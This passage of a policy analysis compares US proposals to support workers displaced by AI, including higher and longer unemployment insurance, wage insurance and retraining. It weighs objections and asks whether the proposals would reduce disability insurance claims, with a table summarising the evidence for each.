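
Leibenluft favours a simpler solution: better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face unusual difficulties. He thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. Both may have the same rent to pay and the same trouble finding work.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also gives priority to UI. It recommends higher and longer benefits, common eligibility rules across states, and stronger incentives for employers to help workers get the benefits they are due. It lists problems with a separate programme for workers displaced by AI, including eligibility and the risk that Congress might not renew it, as happened with Trade Adjustment Assistance.

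Evermore, writing for the National Employment Law Project, opposes adding new programmes to a weak system. In 2020 state computer systems crashed under the number of claims, and criminals flooded the new programmes with false claims. She wants Congress to reform UI before the next crisis and rebuild the Employment Service, a public agency that helps people find jobs. She thinks most unemployed people need help applying their existing skills to other work more than they need long training courses.

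Equitable Growth supports better UI but does not think it would be enough if AI eliminated jobs across many industries at once. UI gives people time to look for work, but it was not designed to prepare them for a new occupation. The organisation's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues for acting now, while the scale of AI job losses is still uncertain.

A programme that covers workers regardless of why they were laid off is easier to run and leaves fewer people out, but it costs more. Many of the additional recipients would soon have found work anyway.

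### Objections and replies

One objection is that higher benefits would keep people out of work for longer. Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found little such effect. Longer benefits can also help people find better jobs. After North Carolina cut UI in 2013, workers there took jobs that paid less and matched their skills less well. But the California results may not apply to Wyden's bill, because benefits there were much lower than 75 percent of pay for many workers. Wage insurance avoids most of the problem because people receive it only once they are working.

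Retraining has a mixed record, yet many recent bills on AI and jobs rely on it, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports. Hyman found that training can help workers, at least if it lasts long enough. But the workers he studied moved from trade-affected industries into other existing kinds of work. Choosing a course for a displaced clerk is harder if AI may soon affect the job she is training for. Evermore's proposal for the Employment Service is cheaper and faster, though it too depends on employers having suitable vacancies.

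Savings on SSDI would not cover the cost of much higher UI benefits. Under Wyden's bill, the packer would receive about $4,500 more over 26 weeks, or $4.5 million for 1,000 workers like him. At the Great Recession's rate, 1,000 people unemployed for six months file about 17.5 extra SSDI applications, which cost the government about $1.8 million at the prices of the time. Even if the higher benefits prevented all of those applications, the savings would fall well short of the cost. The bill would therefore have to be justified mainly by how it helps workers who would not have applied for SSDI.

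### Would the proposals reduce disability claims?

Economists appear to have studied only two of these proposals, longer-lasting and larger UI benefits, for their effect on SSDI claims. Mueller and colleagues found that extending UI had almost no effect, and the evidence on raising benefits is limited. The table shows the evidence for each proposal.

| Proposal | Who would qualify | Amount and duration | Evidence of fewer disability claims |
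|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden: longer UI | People eligible for UI | At least 26 weeks, or 52 when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent | Little or no effect in the Great Recession |
| Wyden: higher UI | People eligible for UI | 75 percent of pay, up to the state's cap | Limited: in one study, people with higher UI benefits were less likely to apply |
| Wyden: Transition Wages | Workers displaced by AI who retrain | 26 extra weeks or up to two years, depending on the report | Presumption |
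| Third Way: wage insurance | Workers in mid-career or later who take lower-paid jobs | Part of the lost pay | Presumption, supported by higher employment among workers around 50 |
| Economic Policy Institute | More workers than now, under common rules | Higher and longer UI | As for higher and longer UI |
| National Employment Law Project | More workers than now, plus job-search help | UI at the level of Wyden's earlier bill, 75 percent of pay for 26 weeks | As for UI; presumption for job-search help |
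| Equitable Growth | All displaced workers | Higher and longer UI, with retraining | As for UI; presumption for retraining |
| AI displacement insurance | Employees and freelancers displaced by AI | Depends on earnings and job prospects | Presumption |

More generous UI could even lead some people to apply for SSDI, because it would give them an income while they waited for a decision. Under current rules, the packer's UI benefits end on 1 August 2026, months before he gets a first decision on his disability claim. With 52 weeks of UI, his benefits would last until the end of January 2027.

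Wage insurance and help finding work have a stronger case in theory, because they make taking a job more worthwhile, and job prospects seem to have mattered more than how long UI lasted in the Great Recession.

If Congress passed Wyden's bill, researchers could directly test how higher UI benefits affect SSDI applications. States could adopt the new benefits at different times before January 2028, so researchers could compare applications in the early states with those in the others. The comparison would be most useful for people over 50, who received most of the extra SSDI awards linked to the Great Recession.
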